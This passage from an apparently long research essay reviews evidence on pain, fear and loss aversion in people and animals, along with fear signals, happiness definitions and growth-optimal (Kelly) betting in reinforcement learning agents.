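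Other conditions separate these two possibilities. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes patients who take morphine after a pain has begun and say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. People with pain asymbolia recognise pain without finding it unpleasant, and some injure or kill themselves. Such harm supports the claim that the unpleasantness matters, although the brain damage that removes it may also cause other problems.

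The same essay gives two examples of partial loss of pain, which are more direct evidence of how strong pain needs to be. Members of the Marsili family in Italy feel pain only briefly. They suffer broken bones and scars, but avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework, and she delayed treatment for a damaged hip until it was almost too late. Both cases suggest that less pain means more damage, so ordinary pain is probably not far stronger than it needs to be for everyday injuries. But this evidence comes from very few people and doesn't cover extreme pain.

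### Fear signals in learning programs

Programmers can vary the strength of a warning and keep everything else the same. Once a program has learned to avoid a disaster, it no longer encounters examples of it. As it continues to learn from other experiences, it forgets the danger and returns to it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem by training a separate "fear" model to predict how likely a disaster was in the near future. They then subtracted a penalty based on that prediction from the values the program learned. This prevented the repeated disasters in their test problems and improved performance in several Atari games.

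Lipton's fear model needs examples of disasters, which a program that cannot restart after a disaster cannot safely collect. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) therefore let a program learn from examples it had not collected itself, much as a young animal learns fear from its parents. The program navigated a simulated pavement where a wrong move ended the episode without a penalty or any other feedback. It compared its latest views with a few remembered sequences that led to danger, and received a negative reward when they were similar. It learned to avoid the fatal places without first dying there.

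Sanchez and colleagues also changed the threshold at which the fear response began. This produced a range of behaviour that they compare with anxiety disorders. A program can therefore become too cautious because its fear response starts too often, even if each response is no stronger than before.

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly fear influenced a simulated agent's decisions. The agent searched a grid for a goal worth 1 and lost 0.1 on each painful square. One part of the agent learned the value of each action from both rewards and punishments. A second part learned only where punishments occurred and pushed the agent to withdraw. The researchers set the second part's share in each decision at 10%, 50% or 90%, and ran the agent for 1,000 attempts.

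With a share of 50%, the agent suffered less pain but took longer to reach the goal. With 90%, it had trouble finding the goal and kept wandering into more pain. The best agent relied heavily on fear at first and less as its surroundings became predictable. It was almost as safe as the agent with a constant share of 50%, and considerably faster.

In another simulation, the agent could take a reward of 0.1 on one side of a maze or cross painful squares to reach a reward of 1 on the other. Crossing carried a penalty of at least 0.5, but the larger reward was still slightly better overall. An agent without the fear system reached both rewards about equally often. The more fear influenced the agent, the less it learned about the value of the route to the larger reward.

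Mahajan and colleagues also tested their model on 28 people, who had to decide in virtual reality whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back to avoid pain. A model with flexible fear captured the participants' choices and reaction times, though the researchers present this only as a basic test.

These simulations are better evidence for a separate fear system than for extreme pain. The penalty for a painful square was only a tenth the size of the reward for reaching the goal. The agent became safer because later rewards could not erase its memory of punishment, but too much fear cancelled the benefit.

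People also lose out when warnings are hard to dismiss. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, participants learned to fear a cue that came before an unpleasant event, then went through 324 trials in which the event never happened. They avoided the cue less as the trials went on, but near the end many were still giving up rewards to avoid it. This persistence would have been sensible if the event had been fatal.

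### Which signal might be a bad feeling

Even if caution needs a strong signal somewhere, that signal doesn't have to be a feeling. The simplest proposal for linking signals to feelings is that a low reward is a bad feeling and a high reward is a good one. But if the dividing line is zero, adding 20 to every score in the worked choice would turn all the agent's suffering into happiness without changing anything it does.

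Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid this by measuring happiness against expectation. They define it as the temporal difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $V(s)$ is the future reward it expected before, and $V(s')$ is what it expects now. The agent is unhappy if $\delta$ is negative. Suppose a designer adds $d$ to every reward in a world without endings. Once the agent has adjusted, all its expectations are higher by $d/(1-\gamma)$, and

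$$(r+d) + \gamma\left(V(s')+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\right) - \left(V(s)+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\right) = \delta.$$

The shift cancels out. Applied to the risky option, the definition gives the following results.

| Design | Estimate of the risky option | Error if it pays | Error if it kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death scores −20 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −22.5 |
| Every score raised by 20 | 22.5 | +2.5 | −22.5 |
| Death scores 0, so the agent gambles | 4.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
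| Total loss scores 0, bad surprises count nine times as much | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Raising the scores removes the negative reward but leaves the negative error just as large. If negative errors are bad feelings, a world of purely positive rewards can still contain terrible feelings. But the agent in the last row is as cautious as the one in the first, and its negative error is no larger than its positive one. In the first three rows, the error for death is nine times as large as the error for success. This is true even for the agent that gambles, so the ratio comes from the rarity of death rather than from caution.

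Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, which matches Grace's calculation that good and bad feelings cancel. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. She is unhappy because her expected future has become much worse. If she had been expecting a crash all along, the news would change little, and the free drink would make her happy. This follows from their definition of happiness, but most people would say that a passenger certain of dying is terrified.

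The definition also does not easily account for pain that somebody fully expects. A patient who wakes every morning with the same backache makes no prediction error, but her back still hurts. Daswani and Leike can accept this, because they treat pleasure as the reward itself and happiness as something separate. Tomasik makes a similar distinction. After training, an animal's dopamine rises at a cue that predicts food, but people report that the main pleasure comes from eating the food.

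Daswani and Leike tested their formula on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people made gambles and rated their happiness. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a formula that added up recent rewards. Expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so the two formulas gave similar predictions, and they call the result inconclusive.

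A bad feeling might also be something other than a low reward or a negative error. Tomasik finds it more plausible that a bad experience is one an agent tries to leave and to have less often. But he admits that seeking one thing often means avoiding another. For example, a program that balances a pole could be described as seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. He also suggests that pain, fear and guilt may each get their character from the other brain processes that accompany them. Gwern sees pain as a sensation that a person is forced to take into account when planning, and thinks a sensation without that effect would not be pain.

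Whether any of these signals comes with an experience is a philosophical question. Psychologists can match signals to the feelings people report, but there is no independent report of feelings to match to a program's signals. Daswani and Leike leave consciousness out of their definition. Tomasik thinks consciousness comes in degrees and that even simple learning programs may have a trace of it. Someone who believes feelings depend on the biology of living brains would say the same programs feel nothing. Both would predict the same behaviour from the agent that chooses 3 over a gamble on 5.

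## What people and animals choose and feel when they lose

People can report how much a loss hurt, and researchers can compare those reports with how hard people try to avoid losses. If multiplicative growth explains why bad feelings are so intense, both the reported hurt and the effort to avoid losses should somewhat resemble the logarithmic curve of long-run growth.

### What the logarithmic curve predicts

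Suppose a woman gains or loses a share $x$ of everything she has. On the logarithmic scale, the gain counts for $\ln(1+x)$ and the loss for $-\ln(1-x)$, so the loss weighs

$$\frac{-\ln(1-x)}{\ln(1+x)}$$

times as much as the gain. The table gives this ratio for several stakes. The last column concerns a fair coin toss in which she might lose the share $x$. It shows how large the prize must be, as a multiple of the possible loss, if repeated tosses are not to shrink her wealth in the long run. The multiple is $1/(1-x)$, because losing a share $x$ and then gaining $x/(1-x)$ brings her back to where she started.

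| Share of wealth at stake | Weight of a loss ÷ weight of an equal gain | Prize needed ÷ possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 2 |
| 61.8% | 2 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 3.59 | 10 |
| 99% | 6.69 | 100 |

For small stakes, the weight ratio is roughly $1+x$, which is barely above 1. It is exactly 2 when $x^2+x=1$, at a stake of about 61.8%. As the stake approaches 100%, the ratio grows without limit, because the gain's weight never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while the loss's weight has no upper bound.

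### How much losses weigh in people's choices

Psychologists usually measure loss aversion with prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the value of every loss is multiplied by a coefficient, λ. If λ is 1, losses and gains count equally, and if it is 2, losses count double.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Economists have most often quoted an older and much less secure figure, 2.25, which Tversky and Kahneman obtained in 1992 from 25 graduate students who made choices without real money at stake. It was the group's median, and they did not report how much the students differed.

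An average near 2 also overstates how loss-averse most people are. In the 2021 working paper version, half of the estimates are below 1.69, though 94% are above 1. In the 85 cases where an article gave both the mean and the median λ of its participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few extremely loss-averse people pull a group's mean upwards. Two narrower reviews also found averages below 2. Walasek and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the raw data behind 19 estimates and got an average of 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) reviewed studies of how consumers choose between brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on their statistical model. They also found less loss aversion in unpublished studies than in published ones, which suggests that journals may prefer large effects.

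Even the lowest of these averages is far above what long-run growth implies. The logarithmic curve gives a ratio of 1.955 only when about 60% of a person's wealth is at stake. More than half of the studies in the working paper were laboratory experiments, which rarely put more than a tiny part of anyone's wealth at risk, and for stakes that small the curve accounts for almost none of the measured asymmetry.

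Someone who attributes loss aversion to irrecoverable losses could answer that it evolved when people owned very little. Losing a day's food in a lean season might have taken a large share of what kept a family from starving, and selection could have favored a rough rule of counting losses double. This is possible, but the rule would then depend on how large a typical loss was for people in the distant past, which nobody has measured. Evidence from other animals might help, though there is little of it. Only one of the 185 studies that Brown and colleagues distinguished was about monkeys.

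### Why bending the curve more doesn't help

The logarithm bends too little for small stakes, but replacing it with a smooth curve that bends more sharply leads to absurd results, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000).

Suppose that a man would refuse a fair coin toss in which he would lose $100 or win $110, whatever his wealth, and that he refuses because each extra dollar benefits him a little less than the last. The $110 he might win must then be worth no more to him than the $100 he might lose, so the average dollar he would gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar he would lose. The last dollar he would gain is worth even less than the average dollar gained, and the last dollar he would lose is worth more than the average dollar lost. These two dollars are $210 apart, so every time his wealth rises by $210, the value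 of one more dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was.

Repeated often enough, this shrinks the value of money to almost nothing. If he becomes $21,000 richer, he has gone through 100 such steps, and one more dollar is worth at most

$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{100} \approx 0.00007$$

of what it was worth before. Adding up all the dollars he could ever win gives a finite total, at most

$$210\left(1+\frac{10}{11}+\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2+\dots\right) = 2{,}310$$

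times the value of one dollar at his present wealth. In the other direction, each step of $210 makes a dollar worth at least 11/10 as much as before. After eight steps, the $1,680 he has lost are worth at least 2,400 present dollars, which is more than everything he could win. He must therefore refuse a fair coin toss between losing $1,680 and winning a billion dollars. Rabin's sharper calculation lowers the loss to $1,000.

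Nobody behaves like this, so a smooth curve is the wrong explanation for refusing the small gamble. Any short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Under a logarithmic curve, for example, the man would refuse to risk $100 for $110 only if his total wealth were less than $1,100. Prospect theory instead puts a kink at the reference point, where the slope changes abruptly however small the stakes are.

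Collins draws the same conclusion for theories based on growth. Maximising long-run growth makes people cautious about large risks, but it gives no special importance to the point where a gain turns into a loss. This is strong evidence against explaining everyday loss aversion by multiplication. It doesn't weaken the explanation of caution about death, because the ratio becomes enormous as losses approach 100%.

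### Gambles that add and gambles that multiply

Multiplication might still explain risk aversion, which the logarithmic curve describes. Suppose a player can toss a coin as often as she likes, and her money rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.05, but the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$, so she will almost certainly lose nearly everything if she continues long enough. If each toss instead adds $50 or takes away $40, the average gain of $5 accumulates. A player who wants her money to grow should therefore refuse the first gamble and accept the second.

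*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people adapt in this way. Eighteen people in Copenhagen each spent two days in a brain scanner and received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, at the start of each day. They first watched how abstract images changed their money. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other, different images multiplied the money by fixed factors, from roughly a half to roughly two. The participants were not told about this difference. Each day they then made 312 choices between two pairs of images, and each image in the chosen pair was equally likely to determine the outcome. They did not see the outcomes, ten of which the researchers applied to their money at the end of the day.

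The researchers described each person's choices with a single number, η, for risk aversion. They assumed that people value an amount of money $m$ at

$$\frac{m^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

which is a straight line when η is 0 and becomes the logarithm as η approaches 1. To make money grow as fast as possible, a player needs an η of 0 on the adding day and 1 on the multiplying day. The participants' η rose by 1.001 on average, and it rose for every one of them. The most likely values for the group were about 0.15 and 1.15, so people were slightly more cautious than the theory requires on both days.

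A simpler check gave a less tidy result. In 25 of the 312 choices, one gamble was better under the straight line and the other was better under the logarithm. Participants chose the gamble that was better under the logarithm 72% of the time on the multiplying day and 49% of the time on the adding day, when people who followed the straight line would usually have rejected it. Participants were clearly more cautious on the multiplying day, but these choices give little evidence that they were neutral towards risk on the adding day.

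One of Collins's objections was that the researchers had discarded image sequences in which the money fell below zero or rose above 5,000 kroner. In his simulations, 90% of the adding sequences would have fallen below zero, and 92% of the multiplying ones would have exceeded the upper limit. Participants therefore saw unusually mild sequences on the adding day, and sequences without the largest runs of gains but with the worst runs of losses on the multiplying day. That alone might have made people more cautious on the multiplying day.

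Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered design. They stopped filtering the sequences, always showed participants their current wealth and applied the outcome of every choice immediately. All 58 people in the analysis were more risk-averse when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to or subtracted from it. The group's most likely η was 0.10 for adding and 1.06 for multiplying, though the second estimate is uncertain (95% range 0.66 to 1.46). The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, so the unanimous result is probably weaker evidence than it seems.

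The new design deals well with the objection about filtered sequences. But it is not an independent replication, because one of the researchers, Hulme, also worked on the original experiment, and another, Peters, developed ergodicity economics, the theory being tested. This theory holds that people should judge a gamble by what happens to one person over time, not by an average over many people who each play once.

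Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, provide more independent but weaker support. They gave 81 people 80 choices between gambles and displayed the actual numbers. Except in a few easy test questions, the two gambles in a pair had the same average outcome, but one was safer. Some participants also saw a running clock, meant to make them rely on intuition. The clock made no difference when outcomes were added, but when they were multiplied, people with the clock chose the safer gamble more often, which was the better choice for growth. The participants had formal training about expected values, so those without the clock may have calculated averages.

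#### What the participants treated as their wealth

Collins's most important objection is that the participants also had money outside the laboratory. Suppose a participant has 1,000 kroner in the game and 100,000 in the bank, and a coin toss will double or halve the game money. If she considers only the game, the toss has a long-run growth rate of zero, so it is worth nothing to her. If she counts everything she owns, she will end up with 102,000 or 100,500 kroner. The geometric mean is about 101,247, so by the logarithmic rule the toss is worth 247 kroner to her, almost as much as its average gain of 250. Someone who wanted her total wealth to grow would therefore be nearly neutral towards risk on both days.

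The participants instead behaved as if the game money were all they had. The abstract of the 2021 journal version refers to "in-game wealth", where the preprint had only "wealth". The replication also measured choices against the money in the game, so the objection still applies. These experiments show that people can adapt quickly when gambles multiply their money, but not that people protect their whole livelihood from ruin.

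Economists also dispute what the adaptation means. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report that Doctor and colleagues criticised the original analysis for applying an unchanging valuation of money to a series of gambles, although people might plan several steps ahead. Someone with a fixed logarithmic preference may accept an unattractive first gamble because winning it would make later ones attractive. She would then look less risk-averse in the adding game even though her preferences hadn't changed. Collins doubted that this applied to the original experiment, because the participants never saw whether they were winning. That reply doesn't apply to the replication, where participants did see this, but they had only 2.2 seconds for each of 160 choices, which leaves little time for elaborate planning. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under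 Uncertainty*, regard ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification.

#### No zero in the game

The Copenhagen experiments also leave out the final losses that the argument about bad feelings depends on. They test only multiplication, which is a separate reason for caution. Wealth could not reach zero in the multiplying game, because every factor was positive, and participants could not leave the adding game in debt. Collins simulated 10,000 people who started with $100 and tossed a coin 100 times to win $50 or lose $40. Their average wealth rose to $609, but 5,439 of them fell below zero at some point. If falling below zero had ended the game, more than half would have missed the later growth. The average gain per toss doesn't show this danger, so Collins argues that a growth theory needs an extra assumption about how people respond to ruin.

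Skjold and colleagues argue that evolution seems to have favoured mental agility over any fixed way of valuing money, since people adjusted within minutes. This supports the view that the mathematics explains caution but does not settle why people feel as they do. The support is only moderate, because the researchers did not measure how anyone felt. If feelings do produce the caution, they must be able to change just as fast, which fits an adjustable signal better than a fixed dread of loss. The experiments also provide little evidence about loss aversion. Collins doubts they could have detected it, because participants always had to choose between two gambles that each combined a gain with a loss.

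### How losses feel when they happen

The evidence Baumeister and colleagues cite about lost money comes from thought experiments, in which people imagine how they would feel. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) compared such predictions with the feelings people reported after gambling. People expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but actual losses affected them less than predicted. Kermer and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how easily they will explain a loss away and overestimate how much they will dwell on it.

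If this is generally true, people can be loss-averse in their choices without suffering more from losses than they enjoy gains. Natural selection could have made them cautious by leading them to expect to feel worse than they will. This supports the view that the mathematics doesn't settle how losses feel, and it weakens the thought experiments as evidence for intense bad feelings. But feeling may still be part of the explanation. Someone who expects a loss to be dreadful may already feel dread, so some of the asymmetry may occur before the loss.

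Surveys of larger losses suggest the opposite. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) used data on tens of thousands of people in Germany and the United Kingdom, and found that a fall in income reduced well-being more than an equal rise increased it. The study also found that this was not because each extra unit of income does less good than the last. This matters for the mathematics because a logarithmic curve is one way to describe such diminishing benefits. People appear to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, as well as weighing them more heavily in their choices, but the curve's bend doesn't explain this.

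In *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (2018), De Neve, Ward and colleagues similarly found, using data from more than 150 countries, that well-being was more than twice as sensitive to economic decline as to growth. The logarithmic curve gives a 3% decline only 1.03 times the weight of 3% growth.

These results need not contradict those of Kermer and colleagues. A small loss in a laboratory has no further consequences, and people can dismiss it in minutes. A cut in income may lead to debt or a move to a worse home, and it gets harder to explain away the longer it lasts. The questions also differ, since someone who rates her well-being in a survey is partly judging how her life is going, while a gambler who has just lost reports a passing mood.

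Other events may also make income losses look more harmful than they are. Illness and divorce can reduce both income and well-being, and a promotion is rarely as large a change as losing a job. In a recession, people whose own pay hasn't changed may fear for their jobs. Expectations matter too. If an employee expects a 2% rise, a 1% rise is one percentage point short and a 1% cut is three points short. A researcher who measures both changes from last year's salary will treat them as a gain and a loss of equal size, although both are disappointments and the second is three times as large.

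The surveys are therefore good evidence that serious losses of income affect people's well-being more than gains do, and weaker evidence that the loss itself causes the whole difference. They support the claim that bad events feel worse, but all three views try to explain that, so the surveys don't favour multiplied losses. They may fit the view of feelings as signals somewhat better, because Groff and Ng already link loss aversion to the danger of starvation.

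In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Shriver describes a study in which people recorded their moods and the day's events for 56 days. Other people rated how good or bad these events would be for the average person. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, the diarists reported significantly more negative than positive feeling. The ratings make the comparison fairer than a simple count of events would, but it still depends on the raters having judged good and bad events on the same scale. If they consistently underrated bad events, the bad events on seemingly balanced days would have outweighed the good ones.

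Shriver acknowledges a related objection from the philosopher James Griffin. If one unit of pain seems to matter as much as three units of pleasure, the units may be wrong, and what looked like three units of pleasure may have been only one. Shriver replies that this conversion needs its own evidence. That is fair, but the original units need evidence too. Comparisons of how people change after events are easier to interpret than claims about how many times stronger pain is than pleasure.

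### When avoidance and feeling come apart

De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010), in *Amygdala Damage Eliminates Monetary Loss Aversion*, studied two people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain important for fear. Both showed far less loss aversion than comparable people without the damage, but they still responded normally to a gamble's average payoff and riskiness.

The argument from long-run growth tends to combine caution about variable outcomes, which the logarithm explains, with the extra weight given to losses. In these patients, only the caution survived the damage. The result also suggests that loss aversion depends on an emotional part of the brain, which supports the reply that humans and other animals act through their feelings. But there were only two patients, and the amygdala does more than produce fear. We also can't tell from their choices whether losing money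 hurt them less or hurt just as much but influenced them less.

Pain shows more clearly how avoidance and feeling are connected. Shriver describes two pathways in the brain. One seems to register a pain's location, type and intensity, and the other makes it unpleasant. Morphine acts more strongly on the second, which would explain why it can make a pain bother patients less without removing it. Surgical damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex can have a similar effect. Shriver attributes pain asymbolia to damage in another brain region, the insula.

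"Intense" can therefore mean either strong or very unpleasant, and a person may recognise a pain as strong without finding it very bad. An explanation of why suffering is intense has to explain the unpleasantness, so evidence that animals detect damage in fine detail is not enough.

Experiments on animals have found similar results. Johansen and Fields found that rats avoided a place where they had received injections that excited the anterior cingulate, even though nothing had hurt them there. Rats given injections that inhibited this region did not avoid a place where they had experienced a painful stimulus. After Dong and colleagues damaged an area of monkeys' brains that has strong connections to the insula, the monkeys could still identify painful stimulation correctly but no longer tried to avoid it. According to Shriver, rats with damage to the anterior cingulate still pull away from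 a painful stimulus at once but seem to lose the desire to avoid it.

So an animal can pull its paw away without the brain activity that Shriver links to suffering, but learning to stay away seems to require that activity. This fairly strongly supports the idea that unpleasantness contributes to avoidance in mammals, on which the first view depends. It also supports part of the second view, because a quick escape is poor evidence of suffering. Researchers observed only what the animals did, so the conclusion that the injections made a place feel unpleasant relies on the similarity between rat brains and the brains of patients who could describe their pain.

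Choice is an even poorer guide to pleasure. Shriver cites a study in which people preferred solutions containing a little morphine to salt water, although they reported no additional pleasure. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system made facial expressions typical of pleasure when given sugar, but were no longer motivated to eat it. Amphetamine, by contrast, made rats press a lever frantically for sugar pellets that they apparently enjoyed no more than before. In another experiment, when researchers stimulated the motivational system, rats ate large amounts of food while their expressions suggested they disliked it.

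Shriver argues from such cases that pleasure and desire can occur separately, whereas suffering always includes some desire for it to end. If so, pain and pleasure are not mirror images. They also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to the ventral pallidum can leave a person unable to feel pleasure, while the anterior cingulate and insula are more important for the unpleasantness of pain. Shriver takes this as evidence against the Epicurean idea, which Vinding mentions, that the greatest pleasure is just the absence of pain.

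Part of Shriver's asymmetry comes from the definition of suffering. If an experience counts as suffering only when the person finds it unpleasant and wants it to stop, no patient could suffer without wanting relief. Likewise, if "pleasure" covered only experiences that people wanted to continue, no one could feel pleasure without that desire. Shriver concedes that neuroscientists have had less success finding the brain's punishment centres than its reward centres, so they may yet find suffering without a desire for relief.

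Even if suffering and avoidance are necessarily connected, that wouldn't determine how intense the suffering is. Shriver holds that how unpleasant a feeling is corresponds to how strongly the animal wants to escape it, but the experiments on damaged brains mostly compare animals that avoid pain with animals that don't. They support the first view by linking feeling to behaviour, but they don't show that the feeling grows in proportion to the behaviour, let alone to the number of offspring at stake. To test that, researchers would have to vary how much an animal stands to lose, keep the injury the same, and find a measure of unpleasantness that doesn't depend on how hard the animal tries to escape.

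## Artificial agents that maximise long-run growth

A trading program that keeps reinvesting a single account fits the mathematics of multiplicative growth better than an animal does. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, point out that an investor's coins, unlike organisms, have no individual luck. Every coin in a losing bet is lost at once, whereas when a snake kills one animal, the other carriers of its genotype live on. Bankruptcy permanently reduces the program's wealth to zero if it has no backup, copies or other source of money.

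### How much to bet

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the best stake for a gambler who reinvests everything. The gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while the betting is still open. The wire is noisy, so each tip is right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p = 1-q$. At even odds, a winner gains as much as he staked. If the gambler always stakes a share $f$ of his capital, then after $W$ wins and $L$ losses he has

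$$V = V_0\,(1+f)^W(1-f)^L .$$

Over a long series of bets, the share of wins approaches $q$, so the logarithmic growth per bet approaches

$$G(f) = q\ln(1+f) + p\ln(1-f).$$

Growth is highest where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$\frac{q}{1+f} = \frac{p}{1-f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f^{*} = q-p.$$

If the tips are right 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of the gambler's capital. His growth is then $0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$ per bet, or about 2%. Kelly's main result was that this growth rate, which is 0.029 when measured in bits, equals the information that the wire carries per game.

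The table shows what happens to a starting capital of 1 over 100 bets.

| Stake | Growth per bet | Capital after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | −∞ | 0 | 83 million |

Any stake above about 39% shrinks the capital in the long run, although every single bet is favourable.

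A gambler who stakes everything on each bet has the highest expected capital, even over a short series. After ten bets, his expected capital is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 times what he started with, compared with 1.5 times for a 20% stake. But he loses everything unless he wins all ten bets, and the probability of that is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. The 20% stake is also risky, with a 37% chance of being behind after ten bets. Five wins and five losses leave the gambler with 82% of his starting capital.

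Betting too little also reduces long-run growth. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, considers a player with $100 who can bet 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she bets $1 each time, she can expect to gain $60 and will almost certainly not go broke. If she stakes 20% of her money each time and gets 180 heads, she ends up with about $42,000.

Kelly also described a case in which his rule does not apply. Suppose the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should then put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payoff, because his gains add up instead of multiplying. An agent that maximises expected capital will stake everything even when its gains do multiply, and even if it has calculated the risk of bankruptcy perfectly. An agent's caution therefore depends on both its objective and how its wealth grows.

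### Is growth the right goal?

Kelly proved that his gambler will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and will stay ahead. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. In the 1970s, the economist Paul Samuelson argued more generally that maximising growth is one goal among many, and that a strategy that almost certainly produces more money need not be better by the gambler's own standards.

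The number η that the Copenhagen researchers used for risk aversion can illustrate the point. A gambler with a given η does best by choosing the stake that satisfies

$$\frac{1+f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

With a 60% chance of winning, this gives a stake of 20% when η is 1 (Kelly's case). A more cautious gambler with an η of 2 should stake 10%, and a bolder one with an η of 0.5 should stake 38%. These stakes stay the same whether 10 bets remain or 10,000. The bold gambler will almost certainly end up poorer than the Kelly gambler, but he knowingly accepts this for the small chance of ending up far richer.

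Peters and other supporters of ergodicity economics reply that growth is not just another preference, because an agent lives through only one history. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) write in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* that utility functions come from personal preferences, whereas the logarithm follows from the way wealth grows. Kelly (1956) similarly wrote that his reason for using the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

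Collins points out that someone with logarithmic utility and someone who maximises growth make the same choices when gambles multiply their wealth, but can differ when gambles add to it or subtract from it. The person with logarithmic utility will refuse any series of bets that might take her wealth to zero. The growth maximiser will accept such a series if the average gain is positive, unless she has another reason to avoid ruin.

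The reply explains why an agent that wants growth should use the logarithm when its wealth multiplies, but it doesn't show that every agent should want growth. Samuelson's bold gambler also lives through only one history, knows the odds and still prefers his larger stake. This gap in the argument matters less for artificial agents, because a designer can choose their goal. Someone who runs a single fund for many years has a good reason to choose growth, but someone who will spend the money after one bet may not.

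Not every argument for caution needs a growth rate. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone will destroy the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, yet a robot that always goes direct will eventually be lost. In this example the points add up, so an ordinary expected total already favours caution if the designer looks far enough ahead. Over $n$ trips, the expected totals are

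$$8{,}910\,(1-0.99^{n}) \quad \text{for the direct route and} \quad 80n \quad \text{for the safe one.}$$

The safe route is better from the 23rd trip onwards. The robot loses the deliveries it can no longer make, much as an animal that dies loses its residual reproductive value.

### Learning when rewards multiply

Most learning programs do not receive a formula like Kelly's. They try actions and estimate which ones bring the most reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a standard program would discover the danger of large stakes by itself. They used the coin that adds 50% to the money at stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails, and let the program choose what share $F$ of its wealth to stake. The growth per toss is

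$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[(1+0.5F)(1-0.4F)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+0.1F-0.2F^2\right),$$

which is highest at a stake of 25%, where wealth typically grows by 0.6% per toss. Expected wealth is highest at a stake of 100%.

The researchers trained the program for 100,000 episodes, then ran it 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, with a starting wealth of 100. Its median final wealth was 0.00025. When they trained it again with the change in the logarithm of its wealth as the reward, the median rose to 5,645. The second program also had the higher mean, 15,883 against 115, although the first was supposed to maximise the mean. The first program's mean depends on rare windfalls, and 100 runs were too few to include them. When the researchers ran the first program a million times, its mean was about 48,000.

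The logarithmic reward prevented ruin, but it did not produce perfect play. A constant stake of 25% would have a median of about 49,800, almost nine times what the second program achieved. In some training runs, the program learned to stake nothing.

Verbruggen and colleagues tried to get the same caution without changing the reward. Their program chooses between a safe action that multiplies its wealth by a fixed amount and a risky one with a good and a bad outcome. Suppose the safe action multiplies wealth by 1.05 and the risky one by 1.5 or 0.6. A program that maximises expected wealth should take the risk as long as the bad outcome has a probability below 50%. One that maximises growth should stop at

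$$\frac{\ln 1.5-\ln 1.05}{\ln 1.5-\ln 0.6} \approx 39\%.$$

They report that programs with neural networks also miss the growth-optimal choice after standard training, so a more powerful learner does not solve the problem. The programs did better when they faced the same choice many times within an episode and carried their wealth forward each time.

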